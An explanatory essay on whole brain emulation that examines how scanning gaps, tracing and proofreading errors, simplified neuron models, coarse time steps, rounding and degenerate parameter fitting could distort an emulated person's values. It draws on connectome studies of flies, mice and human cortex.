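# How Errors in a Brain Emulation Could Change the Values of the Person Emulated

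## What is a brain emulation, and what counts as an error in one?

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model, which should then think and act as the scanned person did. The running copy is called the upload, and the scanned person is called the original. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Much of the technical literature on the idea goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from a 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

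A bad emulation might fail by never reaching a waking state or by producing nonsense. Or it might talk, remember and work much as the original did, but want different things or feel differently about the same things. No human emulation exists, so the evidence on how likely this second outcome is comes from small animals, computer models, the effects of drugs and brain injuries, and argument.

### Neurons, synapses and neuromodulators

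A human brain holds roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an essay on recent fruit fly models, describes the usual working model of how neurons signal. A neuron adds up its inputs until it reaches a threshold, then sends a brief pulse, or spike, down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike sets off a small response in the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses make that cell more likely to spike, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and at which synapses.

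Dopamine, serotonin and the many small signalling molecules called neuropeptides are neuromodulators, which change how whole groups of neurons respond for anywhere from seconds to hours. Mood, drive and alertness depend heavily on them, so they strongly influence what a person wants. Neurons and synapses also change with use, which is how a brain learns. The rules for those changes over minutes to days are the brain's update rules.

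### Emulation and simulation

An emulation reproduces a system's outward results and, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of those results, so that the copy behaves like the original for the same reasons. A simulation needs to reproduce only the results and can use any method that works.

The virtual fruit fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* is a simulation. Its makers recorded how real flies walk and fly, then trained an artificial neural network to move a virtual body in the same way. It moves like a fly, but nobody copied a fly's brain to make it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the human example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will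 most likely produce a made-up answer, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it was gone. The same should apply to values. A diary model could reproduce all the writer's convictions but lack any mechanism to keep them stable in a situation the diary never covered.

Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state x(t) at time t, which changes under input I by a rule f, and let a function g turn the state into an output O:

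x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the system if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as the system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No brain model could meet that standard for long. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have gone on. By this test, an upload that picks tea on a morning when the original would have picked coffee may be working correctly. It is faulty only if errors in its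 workings take it outside the range of what the original could have done under the same noise.

### From brain to running model

The most likely route to an emulation destroys the brain. After death, technicians would fix the tissue chemically or vitrify it (turn it into a kind of glass). They would then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, probably with electron microscopes. Participants in the 2007 workshop thought the images would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging one human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

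Software then traces each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a large table in which, as Mineault describes it, the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

A working model needs much more than a count of synapses, including how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how easily each neuron fires. Electron microscopy also reveals little about which receptors and ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane) a neuron has. Modellers must assign these properties some other way. In small animals, they can fit them to recordings of living neurons. For a human brain, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines combining the map with a library of ready-made models for each type of neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that without recordings, many of the model's parameters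 remain unconstrained. Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, complained more harshly in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the roadmap concentrates on collecting structural data and does not tackle the problem of working out what an unknown component does.

The builders must also choose equations for how neurons fire and rules for how they change. Last, they must run the model with a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some, but not all, of the body. The body model has to supply more than sights and sounds. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and neuropeptides among the signals the brain model should receive.

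### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a model could represent the brain, adapted from a scale that John Fiala proposed at the workshop. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds more detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
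| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of cell chemistry |
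| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Only level 11 leaves nothing out, and it may be too demanding for any computer to run. Quantum physics may also prevent a scanner from collecting the data it requires. Anyone building a practical emulation must therefore leave out detail finer than the chosen level and bet that the loss does not matter.

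Whole brain emulation depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its small-scale details, so a model can ignore them. For example, equations for a laser's overall modes of light predict its behaviour without tracking each atom. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones. Whether the brain has it is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into different behaviour. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no suitable scale below which a model can ignore the details.

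In an informal poll, the consensus among specialists at the workshop was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though no experiment supported this. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual, and probably detail down to level 6 to capture all the effects of ion channels and chemical messengers inside the cell.

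The step from level 4 to level 5 is relevant to values because level 5 is the first to include states of modulation. A plain level 4 model has neurons and synapses but does not explicitly represent how dopamine or serotonin affects them. Yet the current definition of a minimal emulation is at about level 4. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website accompanying their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, a timescale fine enough for spikes, and at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without internal parts. Their short list does not mention neuromodulators or learning. In the full report, they say that meeting the minimum is no evidence of faithfulness, and they set aside the question of whether an emulation would preserve personality.

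### How far emulation has come

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986 but still cannot emulate it. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, represents 136 of the neurons in fine detail and produces the zigzag crawl of a worm following a chemical trail. Its makers checked single cells against electrical recordings for five neurons, inferred the rest by grouping similar cells, and tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation accounts for neuropeptides, though the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them. Worms are also poor subjects for studying what makes one individual different from another, which a human upload would have to preserve.

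The adult fruit fly is the most advanced case. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a complete map appeared in 2024. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a running model by giving every neuron the same threshold and time constant and setting the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the same cells in live flies. Some predictions held and some failed, according to a Russian review in Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", 2026). The model gets feeding roughly right, which is impressive for one so crude, but it is weaker evidence about anything that depends on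 differences between cells, because its neurons differ only in their wiring and the type of signal they send.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a brain model of more than 125,000 neurons, derived from Shiu's, to a virtual body. But the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly a work in progress. Critics wanted more evidence than a video. The article *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* questioned how the brain model could steer the body when it seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, called for agreed definitions and measures of success.

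Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team replied with an experiment. They connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained it until it could move the fly. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* explains that the hybrid was a warning that deep learning can hide such a mismatch. With enough training, a model of the wrong brain can produce realistic movements, so lifelike movement alone cannot show that anyone has emulated a brain.

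In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the previously missing connection between brain and body. Hobbyists soon had the network playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

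Mammals are much further off. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest dense reconstruction covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some groups have run simulations approaching the human brain in scale, but these use simplified neurons to test hardware and don't emulate any particular person's brain. Eon plans a mouse emulation within two years, while Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts a human one "likely in the next few decades". Zanichelli and colleagues find that models of all species still largely omit neuromodulation.

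### Grades of success, and what "values" means

Most criteria for success concern what an emulation can do. In the roadmap, an "individual brain emulation" must resemble the original brain more than any other, and must keep most of its memories and skills. The entry does not mention values. An upload could also meet the first condition and still differ somewhat from the original. Bostrom's book more openly describes the aim as capturing enough of the brain's function for the emulation "to perform intellectual work".

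Bostrom then distinguishes three grades of emulation. A high-fidelity emulation has the full set of "knowledge, skills, capacities, and values" of the emulated brain. A distorted emulation has dispositions that are "significantly non-human in some ways" but can do mostly the same intellectual labour. A generic emulation is somewhat like an infant in that it lacks the adult's skills and memories but can learn most of what a normal human can, and it may also be distorted. The distorted grade is worrying because such an emulation would largely pass a test of intellectual work, so builders who stop improving the model once it can do the job may end up with a distorted emulation.

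The three grades also leave a gap. Suppose an upload is as clever as the original person and recognisably human, but colder towards her children and fonder of risk. Its values have changed, so it is not high-fidelity. Plenty of people are like that, though, so it is hardly distorted in Bostrom's sense either. Such changes may be the hardest to catch, because a stranger would notice nothing odd about the upload.

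Bostrom thinks the first emulations would probably fall short of high fidelity. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he writes that a cruder technology would first yield "a distorted human-ish mind". His reason is that things tend to work imperfectly before they work perfectly. That is plausible, but it does not show that the imperfections would affect values rather than memory or arithmetic. However, the roadmap suggests that early emulations might need finer detail than later ones, because their builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out. Cautious builders with powerful scanners might therefore start with more detail than necessary, but only if they had enough data and computing power.

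"Values" here means what a person wants, cares about and would endorse on reflection, together with the emotional dispositions that sustain them. The definition includes these dispositions because people rarely care about things through conviction alone. A man who no longer enjoys his friends' company may still believe they matter, but sooner or later he stops calling them. A person who forgets a friend's birthday has lost a memory, and their values have changed only if they also no longer mind forgetting. Value distortion is a change in values caused by a fault in the emulation rather than by experience or reasoning. Whether every such change should count as an error is a separate question, since people's values also shift in ordinary life.

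### Four kinds of error

The scan may not record every value the model needs, such as the strength of a synapse or the density of a receptor. Someone then fills in a typical value, which hides the gap. If all of an upload's dopamine receptor values came from a population average, its reward system would work, but it would be the average person's rather than the original's.

The data can also be wrong. Tracing software sometimes fuses two neurons into one or loses a fibre halfway along its course. In the fly map, a machine-learning program predicts from the images which chemical each synapse releases, and a wrong prediction can make an excitatory synapse inhibitory in the model. Random errors tend to cancel out because they affect parts of the model independently, but systematic errors don't. If the program mislabels one type of cell throughout the brain, every circuit that uses that cell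 shifts the same way.

The model can be wrong even if the data are perfect. In the notation above, the builders know the state x but have chosen an F that differs from f. They might treat a branching neuron as a single point, for example, or use the wrong update rules. Wrong update rules could be especially hard to detect, because the upload might match the original closely on its first day and then drift over the following weeks as it learned in a slightly different way.

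The conditions in which the emulation runs can also be wrong, which is an error in the input I. If a flawless brain model ran in a virtual body that never got hungry or tired and released no stress hormones, the upload might become listless or reckless. The fix would be to repair the body, not the brain model, so it would make sense to check the surroundings before blaming the scan. An upload could also change without any error. Someone who wakes to find that she is software, and that her original is dead, may well come to care about different things. That change in her values is not a distortion if she reaches it through grief and reflection, as the original might have done in her place.

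## What do scanning and reconstruction get wrong?

Many of the gaps and mistakes in an emulation's data arise during scanning and tracing, before anyone models the neurons. These errors are unusually well measured because the teams that mapped a fly's brain and small blocks of mammalian cortex checked their work and published their error rates.

### What an electron microscope shows

An electron microscope uses electrons instead of light and can show details a few nanometres across. Before slicing brain tissue, technicians fix it, stain it with heavy metals to add contrast, and set it in resin. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped the largest human sample, which surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. According to ScienceAlert, the team cut the sample into 5,019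 slices averaging 33.9 nanometres thick.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes cutting a similar block of mouse brain over 12 days, with people watching in shifts around the clock to catch problems that could ruin several slices in a row. Five microscopes then took about six months to image the slices. In the part they reconstructed, the team lost only about 0.1% of the slices and never two in a row. Folds in the remaining slices were the main cause of later errors. Software can realign the picture on either side of a fold, but it can't restore the tissue hidden inside.

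A synapse has a recognisable shape in the finished images. *Polyadic synapses introduce unique wiring architectures in T5 cells of Drosophila*, a study of cells in the fly's visual system, lists four markers: small bubbles of transmitter, a dense T-shaped bar on the sending side, a narrow gap, and a dark patch on the receiving side. The receptors sit in and around that dark patch, where they blend together, so two synapses can look the same but carry different types or amounts of receptor. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, add that electron microscopy misses receptors that act outside ordinary synapses. Neuromodulators work through receptors, so the images leave out much of what sets a person's motivation.

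*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) also maps only the fly's chemical synapses, because identifying electrical ones (direct channels between cells) would take sharper images. It pools the software's guesses for all of a neuron's synapses to assign the neuron one small-molecule transmitter, on the assumption that each neuron releases only one. Pooling corrects scattered wrong guesses, but some fly neurons release two such transmitters, and the map still records only one.

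### What expansion microscopy adds

Expansion microscopy physically enlarges tissue before imaging it. Tavakoli and colleagues attach a mouse brain's proteins to a gel that absorbs water. Heat and chemicals then loosen the tissue so that it doesn't resist stretching, and the gel swells about fourfold, moving the proteins apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. A second swelling gel brings the total expansion to about sixteenfold. After the team stains nearly all the protein with a fluorescent dye, an ordinary light microscope can distinguish features that were about 20 nanometres apart side to side in the original tissue, or about 50 nanometres apart in depth.

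Researchers can also add antibodies, which stick to particular proteins and carry their own dyes. Tavakoli and colleagues used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to locate one kind of glutamate receptor. A single scan can therefore show both the wiring and some of the chemistry, which is an advantage for emulation.

Expansion microscopy can show only some of the brain's molecular detail. Each extra protein needs another colour and more imaging time, and the brain has far more kinds of receptor than the few proteins labelled here. To save colours, the team trained a neural network to predict the locations of two synaptic proteins from the general protein stain. They did this only for excitatory synapses, because inhibitory ones have a less distinct structure. Expansion also damages some of the sites that antibodies recognise, so a protein can be present but not show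 up in the image. The largest volume they imaged was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

### What preservation may destroy

Chemical fixation does not keep the exact shape of the spaces between cells, as Tavakoli and colleagues acknowledge. The human sample shows clearer damage. Its blood vessels had collapsed and the ends of the astrocytes (support cells) around them had swollen, so *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit*, a study of small blood vessels, used the sample only to confirm some findings from the mouse. The mice in the expansion study had fixative pumped through their circulation, which reaches the whole brain quickly. Surgeons can't do that with tissue they have removed from a patient, and conditions may also be far from ideal in someone who has died of an illness.

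Collapsed vessels may not matter much, because an emulation has no blood to circulate. Swelling that moves or distorts fine branches would matter more, because it could make them harder to trace. Fixation also stops all electrical activity. It may not hold small dissolved molecules in place, so a scan probably would not record how much dopamine or stress hormone was present at death. But these levels vary over a day without changing what a person cares about. Losing the receptors, or the features that show how strong each synapse is, would be worse because these persist from day to day.

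### Broken neurons, fused neurons and missing synapses

Tracing software makes a split error when it loses track of a fibre partway along, so everything beyond the break is missing from the neuron's reconstructed circuit. It makes a merge error when it fuses two neurons, so each appears to have the other's connections. The software can also miss real synapses, report false ones, or assign a real one to the wrong cells. *RoboEM* describes a program that repairs splits by steering through an axon or the thin neck of a spine (a small bump on a dendrite that receives a synapse).

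| Tissue | Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fly brain | Dorkenwald and colleagues | Synapses whose sending side is attached to a proofread neuron | 93.7% |
| Whole fly brain | Dorkenwald and colleagues | Synapses whose receiving side is attached to a proofread neuron | 44.7% |
| Mouse cortex | Bae and colleagues | Reported synapses that are real | 96% |
| Mouse cortex | Bae and colleagues | Real synapses that the software found | 89% |
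| Mouse cortex | Bae and colleagues | Synapses assigned to the right partners | 98% |
| Mouse cortex | *RoboEM* | Spine heads attached to their dendrite, before and after repair | 70%, 94% |
| Human cortex | *RoboEM* | Splits per millimetre of axon, before and after repair | 65, 28 |
| Mouse hippocampus, expanded | Tavakoli and colleagues | Spines attached wrongly after proofreading | 2.8% |

The accuracy of the fly reconstruction depends heavily on how it is measured. When proofreaders went over 826 of the fly's neurons again, the existing reconstructions scored 99.2% by volume. Yet the map contains only 54.5 million of roughly 130 million detected synapses. The receiving sides of synapses mostly sit on fine twigs, which add little to a neuron's volume and which proofreaders often left unattached. This is tolerable for many purposes, because fly neurons usually connect through several synapses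 and a connection that has lost half of them is still visible. But the share of attached synapses varies between regions of the fly's brain, so a model that sets connection strengths by counting synapses, as Philip Shiu's does, couldn't fully correct the loss by scaling every connection up by the same factor.

A human axon can be many centimetres long, but in the human tissue the software's traces broke about once every 15 micrometres of axon before the repair program ran and about once every 36 micrometres afterwards.

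### What proofreading corrects

Proofreaders rejoin split neurons and separate merged ones, which also determines which neuron each synapse belongs to. Proofreading works well where people have done it, but it is slow. In the mouse block, 17,753 neurons were fused together in 7,050 objects, and Bae and colleagues have since separated almost all of them. But a single axon can need between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week, so one axon may take from a day to two weeks or more. By September 2024 the team had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons out of about 84,000, and had traced some of these much further than others. Proofreading the fly's whole brain took about 33 person-years.

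AI will probably reduce this labour greatly, but some errors would remain even if the tracing were perfect. Tracing an axon correctly does not find a synapse that the detector missed, recover tissue lost in a fold, or reveal a receptor.

Partial proofreading can also introduce bias. In the fly, volunteers from many laboratories first proofread the neurons they were studying. In the mouse, the software traced inhibitory axons more completely than excitatory ones, probably because inhibitory axons are slightly thicker. A model built from the uncorrected map could have too little excitation. A map that relied on the general protein stain in expanded tissue might instead show too little inhibition, because inhibitory synapses are harder to see there. Nobody has built either model and measured the effect, but either error would push the whole network in one direction.

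### Why some errors cancel and others don't

Suppose that a neuron receives n inputs of equal strength, all of them active, and that each has the same chance p of being missing from the map. If the losses are independent, the total input falls by a share p on average. The spread around that average (the standard deviation), as a share of the full total, is

spread = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 5%, the spread is about 0.26 percentage points for a neuron with 7,000 inputs, a common rough figure for the human cortex. Almost every such neuron will therefore lose very close to 5% of its input. If the builders know the loss rate, they can largely correct for it by making every remaining input about 5.3% stronger.

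With only 10 inputs, the spread is about 7%. Roughly 60% of these neurons lose nothing, 32% lose a tenth of their input, and 9% lose a fifth or more. Strengthening every input by 5.3% corrects the average, but it gives the first group too much input and still leaves the others with too little.

Now suppose the map is complete but the builders have set the strength of one type of receptor 5% too low throughout the brain. Every neuron that depends on that receptor receives 5% too little signal through it, whether it has 10 inputs or 7,000, because all the inputs have the same error.

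Many real errors lie between these two cases. A fold can hide a whole patch of synapses, and a break in an axon removes everything beyond it. If ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two inputs, the spread becomes

spread = √(p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If the error rate p is 5% and the correlation ρ between errors is only 0.1, the share of wrong inputs to a neuron with 7,000 inputs has a spread of about 7 percentage points, the same as for a neuron with 10 inputs whose errors are independent. Having many inputs protects a circuit only if the errors are independent, and readers usually cannot tell from a published error rate whether they are.

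Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections in the fly with fewer than five synapses. This filter should remove most false connections if false synapses occur independently, because they will rarely fall between the same pair of neurons five times. But one merge error can give a neuron a long piece of another's axon, along with many false synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* examined strong connections in the mouse cortex, where the original reconstruction showed more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons joined by at least four synapses. Automated proofreading identified about 97% of these pairs as merge errors. The fly map is more reliable, because people have proofread its neurons and strong connections are common there.

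Expansion microscopy could produce a different kind of shared error. Tavakoli and colleagues measured an average expansion of 15.44 times, with a standard deviation of 1.68, and used the average to convert their measurements back to the original size. If one brain expanded by one standard deviation more than the average, the conversion would overstate every length in it by about 11% and every volume by about 36%. Builders who inferred synapse strength from size would then make every synapse too strong. Measuring the expansion of each brain separately would prevent this.

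Pathways with few cells or few connections are therefore the most vulnerable to scanning errors, along with properties that the builders assign to many cells at once. The fly has many sparse pathways. A typical neuron inside its brain has 11 input partners, counting only connections of five or more synapses, close to the 10-input case above. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* notes that most cell types in the central brain consist of one neuron and its mirror image on the other side. Only 80 of the fly's 139,255 mapped neurons are endocrine cells, which release hormones. Losing a few of them would barely change the map's overall accuracy but might greatly change the fly's hunger or response to stress.

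The human brain has far more cells of most types, so it should be better protected against losing individual neurons, but the extra cells don't protect it against a mistake shared across many of them. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that even rare omissions may add up to erase or distort memories, depending on how the errors are distributed and how robustly the brain stores information. The effect on values depends on the same two factors, and neither is known for a human brain.

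### How the brain's own noise compares

A living brain is noisy too, which helps show how much accuracy an emulation needs. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the rat's barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. Those spikes can affect further neurons, so a tiny disturbance spreads quickly. They calculated that this makes a neuron's voltage vary randomly by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that this variation carries no information.

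Even a perfect copy would therefore soon stop matching its original spike for spike. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact timing of each spike is too unreliable. If so, a copy's neurons could fire at quite different times and still process the same information.

Other researchers think timing matters more than this. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* argues that recordings from living animals show brief, large voltage swings, which are consistent with many neurons firing together and conflict with a leading model behind the rate-only view. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, closely tracked mice as they touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the recorded spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and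 the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Some of the apparent noise in other experiments may therefore come from unmeasured movements.

Both sides may be partly right. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) describes a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex. Random release of transmitter at the synapses made two runs of the model diverge rapidly. But when weak signals arrived from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, the network could briefly produce spikes at reliable times despite the chaos. An upload might likewise need accurate spike timing when it responds to the world, but not in its background activity.

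A person's values depend on lasting features of her brain, such as the strengths of synapses and the density of receptors, which repeatedly push her neural activity in the same direction. Hearing a car horn at breakfast may alter the timing of her neurons' spikes for the rest of the morning, but she still loves her sister and dislikes gambling. An upload that keeps these lasting features could have different thoughts from the original within a minute and still want the same things.

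But noise changes from moment to moment, whereas a scanning error stays in the model. Suppose a neuron's voltage varies randomly by 3 millivolts, and a faulty receptor value lowers it by a constant 0.3 millivolts. At any one moment, the noise is ten times larger than the error. Averaging over 100 independent moments reduces the noise to 0.3 millivolts, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.03, but the error is still 0.3. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's noise. That standard is too lenient if builders compare the two only at single moments. If an upload's circuits responded slightly too weakly to her children's distress, she might seem normal on any one evening but still be a colder parent over a year.

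## What is lost when neuron models are simplified or fitted?

Even with a perfect scan, builders would have to choose equations for how each neuron responds and changes. The same equations run in millions or billions of cells, so mistakes in them are more likely to be systematic than tracing mistakes are.

### Point neurons and branching neurons

A common simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the whole cell as one point with a single voltage V:

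τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here I is the total current from all the synapses, R is the cell's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage, V, leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Philip Shiu's fly model uses neurons of this kind.

A multi-compartment model instead divides the cell into small compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and calculates how current flows between neighbouring compartments. According to Linssen and Koene, a model built from a microscope scan typically starts with thousands of them.

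The compartments are useful because dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, do more than add them up. Many cortical dendrites carry NMDA receptors, which pass far more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so inputs that arrive close together on one branch can boost each other. Two inputs that each raise the voltage by 1 unit alone might together raise it by 2 units if they arrive on different branches and by 4 if they share a branch. A point neuron has no branches, so it must produce the same rise in both cases. If a modeller fitted it to an even mix of the two, that rise would be 3 units, which is too high for separate branches and too low for a shared one.

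David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how hard this behaviour is to imitate. They fed random input to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from NMDA receptors acting in branched dendrites.

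An emulation doesn't necessarily need a deep network for every neuron, because a modeller can write down the physics of the dendrites directly instead. The number of layers measures how many very simple units it takes to imitate the cell. The team was also imitating another computer model, so the result can't reveal anything that model left out. But it does suggest that a point neuron misses much of what such a cell can do.

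Linssen and Koene report that modellers can merge many of a neuron model's compartments and still keep most of the neuron's responses, with the error growing gradually as the number of compartments falls. There is no accepted rule for how many compartments are enough, and the answer depends on the inputs used in the test. A team that simplified its neurons until they barely passed a test with ordinary input might not notice that they responded wrongly to the unusual input produced by terror or infatuation. Brown, a scientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, makes the same complaint about emulation in general, that researchers have not agreed on what "good enough" means.

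Cost will influence how builders simplify an emulation. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 28 April 2026, djbinder estimates that a multi-compartment neuron takes roughly 100 times as much computing as a point neuron. Yet in the essay's reference design, where every neuron has five compartments, neurons account for only about 2% of the computing and synapses for the other 98%. Builders short of money would therefore save the most by simplifying or removing synapses. djbinder considers deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of them, which might cut the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. Nobody has validated this in a realistic brain model. The error would also be systematic, because only weak synapses would be deleted. If a recent friendship or a half-formed habit depended on weak synapses, it might be among the first things lost.

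### Time steps and rounding

A digital computer advances a model in small time steps. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, and Linssen and Koene note that modellers often choose its size by rule of thumb. If the step is 1 millisecond, two neurons that should fire at 10.1 and 10.9 milliseconds may both fire at 11. A third neuron that receives input from both then gets one strong input instead of two weaker ones, and it may fire when it should not. David Hansel and colleagues (1998), in *On numerical simulations of integrate-and-fire neural networks*, found that standard methods needed very small steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks accurately. They also proposed a simple correction, so careful builders can avoid most of this error.

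False synchrony could affect learning too. Many synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons they connect fired first, and a coarse time step can erase that order.

Rounding is a similar problem. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of the more usual 32 or 64 saves memory, but in the standard 16-bit format the next number above 1 is about 1.001. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 1 and each of a thousand small experiences should add 0.0004. The computer would round every result back down to 1, so the synapse would never change instead of reaching 1.4. A single change of 0.4 would be stored almost exactly. An upload with this fault might therefore learn from shocks but not from routine kindness. djbinder recommends storing running totals such as synapse strengths at higher precision, which would fix the fault but use some extra memory.

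### Degeneracy

Even with good equations, the builders still need parameter values, such as the number of each kind of ion channel in a neuron. If the scan doesn't record these values, the builders may adjust them until the model's activity looks right. But different values can produce the same observed activity, a problem called degeneracy.

The best-known evidence comes from a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, where groups of neurons fire in turn to make a steady rhythm. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of neuron properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range that the team had recorded from real lobsters. Some had almost identical rhythms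 even though their synapses and ion channels differed widely.

A circuit doesn't need one exact set of parameter values to work, so moderate errors in an emulation may do no visible harm. But for the same reason, a model can match the original circuit's rhythm without having the same parameter values.

A toy circuit whose output is a × b shows why that could matter later. Setting (a, b) to (2, 3) or to (1, 6) gives 6 either way, so the two versions can't be distinguished by their output. If a neuromodulator then raises a by 1, the first version gives 3 × 3 = 9 and the second gives 2 × 6 = 12.

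| Setting (a, b) | Output at rest | After adding 1 to a | After doubling a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| (1, 6) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| (1.5, 4.5), the average of the two | 6.75 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

If a setting gives 6 at rest, adding 1 to a changes the output to (a + 1)b, or 6 + b, so the new output reveals b. Doubling a gives 12 whatever the value of b, so only some disturbances can expose a wrong setting.

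The last row of the table shows the risk of averaging. Builders who lack a person's own parameter values may use population averages, but the average of two working circuits may not behave like either one. In *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002), Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged many settings that each made a simulated neuron fire one spike per burst, and the neuron with the averaged settings fired three. A person's ion channels and synapses have presumably adjusted to one another over a lifetime, so replacing even one of their values with a typical one could do more damage than the size of the error suggests.

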